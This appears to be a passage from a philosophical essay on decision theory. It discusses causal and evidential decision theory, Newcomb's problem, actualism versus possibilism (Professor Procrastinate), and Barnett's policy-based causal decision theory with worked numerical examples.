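In this proof, intervening on a policy means setting each of the later acts, not the rule that produces them, which a predictor might already have inspected. The result is therefore compatible with the blackmail case, where the benefit of refusing comes from the researcher's prediction of the rule. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a prediction already made is part of the hidden state, so intervening on later acts can't change it.

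An agent can still influence a prediction by acting before the predictor makes it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs before the prediction, it will take one box and the predictor will foresee this, so signing is worth $700,000. If it doesn't sign, it will take both boxes and expect $501,000, assuming it thinks the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full. A CDT agent therefore signs. Under either version of EDT, the agent expects $990,000 without the contract, so it doesn't sign.

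CDT's advice also depends on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can rewrite any of their models with a single hidden state, without changing the probability of any act or perception that the agent can observe. Uncertainty about a hidden cause then becomes chance in how the environment responds to the act, and CDT gives the same advice as the version of EDT that conditions on the next act. They regard it as an open question how a modeller should decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

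### Rules that the agent will not follow

In another of Everitt and colleagues' cases, the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Under the version of EDT that conditions on the whole policy, "look, then take one box" scores 990,000 dollars, which ties for the highest score. But an agent that looked and saw the million would take both boxes to get 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues therefore exclude this policy. They allow a policy only if, after every possible history, the act it prescribes is still best by the agent's own standard.

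Moral philosophers disagree about whether to exclude plans in this way. The main example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter adapted in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write them, the student will get no job. She is able to write them, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

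*Possibilism* implies that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could carry out over her life. According to *actualism*, she ought to decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed.

In a causal graph, the disagreement resembles one about which variables to intervene on. Let the first-rate job be worth 10, the second-rate job 5 and no job 0. If we set both her answer and her later writing, the best combination scores 10 and includes agreeing. If we set only her answer and treat the writing as one of its effects, agreeing scores 10p, where p is the probability that she would write the comments. Declining scores 5, so she should agree only if p is above 0.5. In the example p is 0, so she should decline.

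The best argument for possibilism is that the professor is able to write the comments. If her own laziness can cancel her obligation to help, bad character becomes an excuse. The encyclopedia gives the extreme case of a murderer who could kill nobody but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. On actualism, he ought to kill one today. Possibilism also preserves the principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. Jackson and Pargetter have to reject this principle, because they hold that the professor ought to agree and write the comments, but also that she ought not to agree.

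Actualists reply that by agreeing, the professor would bring about the worst outcome, which could be far worse than a lost job. They add that a friend who knew her well would tell her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts that the friend should say this, but denies that the professor ought to decline. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right.

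Feldman's answer may work for moral obligation, but it doesn't help much with a theory meant to guide an agent's own choices. The professor can't usefully give herself false advice. She has to decide how to answer today, knowing what she would do later. Christopher Woodard makes a similar point with a purely practical example. Someone afraid of flying would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but if he bought the ticket, he wouldn't board. That seems clearly relevant to whether he should buy it.

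Still, actualism goes wrong if it treats all of an agent's other acts as facts. Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, describes a doctor who can inject a patient with either or both of two drugs, one with each hand. Both drugs together will cure him, either one alone will kill him, and with neither, he will live with a painful condition. She intends to kill him by giving him only drug A. If we take it as given that she won't inject drug B, she ought not to inject drug A either. But she could form the intention to cure him, and she would then inject both. Portmore concludes that when we ask whether an agent ought to perform one act, we shouldn't hold another act fixed if she now has the same control over both.

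Smith, writing as Holly Goldman, distinguished two senses in which an agent can perform a series of acts. In the first, she can perform the series if she can perform the first act and could perform each later one after performing those before it. In the second, stricter sense, she can perform a later act only if wanting to now would lead her to perform it. The doctor can inject both drugs in both senses. The professor can write the comments in the first sense, but not in the stricter one if no intention she forms today would lead her to write them. Smith came to prefer the stricter sense for moral principles, because an agent can't use advice to carry out a plan that she would abandon no matter what she intended now.

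In the stricter sense, a rule is available to a robot if the robot can store it today and its program will follow it tomorrow, even if breaking it would then score higher. If tomorrow's program will recalculate and override the rule, the designer should treat the later act as a likely effect of today's choice. Pollock's conditional policies deal with the different problem of agents who may be unable even to try an act.

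### Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory

An agent who can bind herself in advance can choose a policy because of what others will predict. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, goes further and holds that choosing to take one box in Newcomb's problem also means choosing to *have been* a one-boxer. He keeps Pearl's interventions but moves the action node to a policy node, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. If π_a is the policy of taking act a in the present problem, the value of the act is

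U(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(Policy = π_a)) · u(o)

If the prediction is reliable, setting the policy to one-boxing almost guarantees the million, so this theory recommends taking one box. Barnett treats two policies as the same if they prescribe the same act in the present problem. The agent then compares only as many policies as she has acts, instead of mⁿ.

Unlike the abstract computation in functional decision theory, the policy node is physical. Barnett defines it as the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, even if that was written on a napkin, as long as the napkin caused the later versions. He requires the system to implement the procedure, not just determine the agent's policy, because if the universe is deterministic, its initial state also determines the policy, and nobody would say the agent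 controls that state.

Under this definition, an agent's policy node depends on the agent's history. Suppose a professor writes a precise algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The whiteboard is the policy node for both agents. If they meet in a prisoner's dilemma, setting that node changes what both do, so each should cooperate. Suppose instead that the professor writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently come up with the same algorithm and build agents exactly like those in the first case. Each agent then has its own policy node, which has no effect on the other agent, so each should defect.

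Barnett disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein about a version of the blackmail case in which the researcher has already copied the program's original source code. The program can still modify itself so that it will never pay, and the researcher will take this into account. Let p be the probability that he releases the virus. If the program thinks that modifying itself can't affect p, it expects to lose 150p million dollars if it does so and 100p million if it doesn't, so it leaves itself alone. Soares and Fallenstein think a program using policy-based CDT would make the same mistake, because nothing it does now affects a copy of its old code. Barnett replies that the old code *is* the policy node. It caused both the copy and the program's present behaviour, so intervening on it changes both.

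Where the node belongs remains open to dispute. Barnett wants his theory to recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But if the lesion were part of the physical system that implements the agent's policy, setting the policy might also remove the lesion, and the theory would then recommend not smoking. Barnett thinks it more natural to treat the lesion as an influence on the policy, but he admits that the line between an influence and a part of that system looks "worryingly arbitrary".

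He considers three problems for policy selection:

- *Control.* An agent may be able to choose her acts but not her policy, because the policy is what makes her the agent she is. Barnett answers that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act, so anyone who freely chooses an act in each problem thereby chooses a policy.
- *Changing the problem.* A follower of CDT would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but critics say that this doesn't tell her what to do once the boxes are in front of her. Barnett answers that his theory still selects an act for that moment and only evaluates it differently.
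- *Precommitment and rational irrationality.* The theory seems to imply that an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, even if she never did so. It also seems to imply that she can never gain by making herself irrational.

Barnett's answer about control doesn't show enough for his argument. Someone who takes one box today has settled which choice her policy assigns to this problem, but it doesn't follow that she caused an earlier physical copy of the policy to contain that choice. Barnett grants that a defender of CDT could accept that the agent chooses a policy and still deny that the policy's effects on a past prediction matter. His reply about changing the problem is similarly weak, because it evaluates the act by what would have been best before the prediction, which is what the critics object to.

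He discusses precommitment using the example of a gym membership that costs 600 dollars and is worth 550 to you. You get a 100-dollar discount if you registered your interest last year, and your credence that you did is p. Signing up is therefore worth 100p − 50 dollars on average, so you should do it only if p is at least 0.5. The best plan would have been to register and then sign up, for a gain of 50 dollars. If that plan were one of your policies now, then according to the theory you should sign up even if p were 0.1, although you would lose 40 dollars on average.

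Barnett avoids this by comparing only "sign" and "don't sign" and leaving p the same for both. He argues that if you are really uncertain whether you registered, your policy doesn't control that earlier act. This restriction gives the right advice, but the advice depends on how finely the modeller divides the policies. Barnett concedes that a critic might call the restriction ad hoc, but replies that the gym problem itself imposes it.

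Barnett takes an example of useful irrationality from Derek Parfit. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him too irrational for threats to work. Barnett agrees that the man should take the drug, but thinks his behaviour afterwards is also rational because it belongs to the best plan. That behaviour includes letting the robber escape without noting his number plate. The drug is still useful because nothing else would convince the robber that threats won't work.

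Barnett also holds that the agent shouldn't condition on anything she observes between the policy node and the act. In one of his cases, a psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for 5 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives you 1,000,000 dollars, provided he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the 5 dollars. Barnett's theory recommends paying, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = 499,997.50 dollars.

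He admits that he has no compelling argument for paying in that case. He relies instead on another example of Parfit's, in which a driver stranded in the desert can't lie convincingly. A stranger will rescue her only if she will pay him once she is home. If she conditions on being safely home, she won't pay, so the stranger leaves her in the desert. An agent who ignores that observation pays and gets the lift.

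An agent that ignores later observations can choose badly if its list of policies is as short as Barnett makes it. If the robot's policy node precedes the reading from the machine's perfect sensor, the robot doesn't condition on that reading. With only the policies "shut down" and "leave running", shutting down scores −26 and leaving the machine running scores 0, so the robot leaves it running even when the display reads "hot". To avoid this, the list has to include "shut down only if the display reads hot", which scores 1. Barnett says that an agent uses its policy to choose an act in light of what it observes, but that requires policies that cover more than one observation. Dai's copies need such policies too, because "answer A with label 1" doesn't specify what the copy with label 2 will do. Once the list includes every such rule, it has mⁿ entries again.
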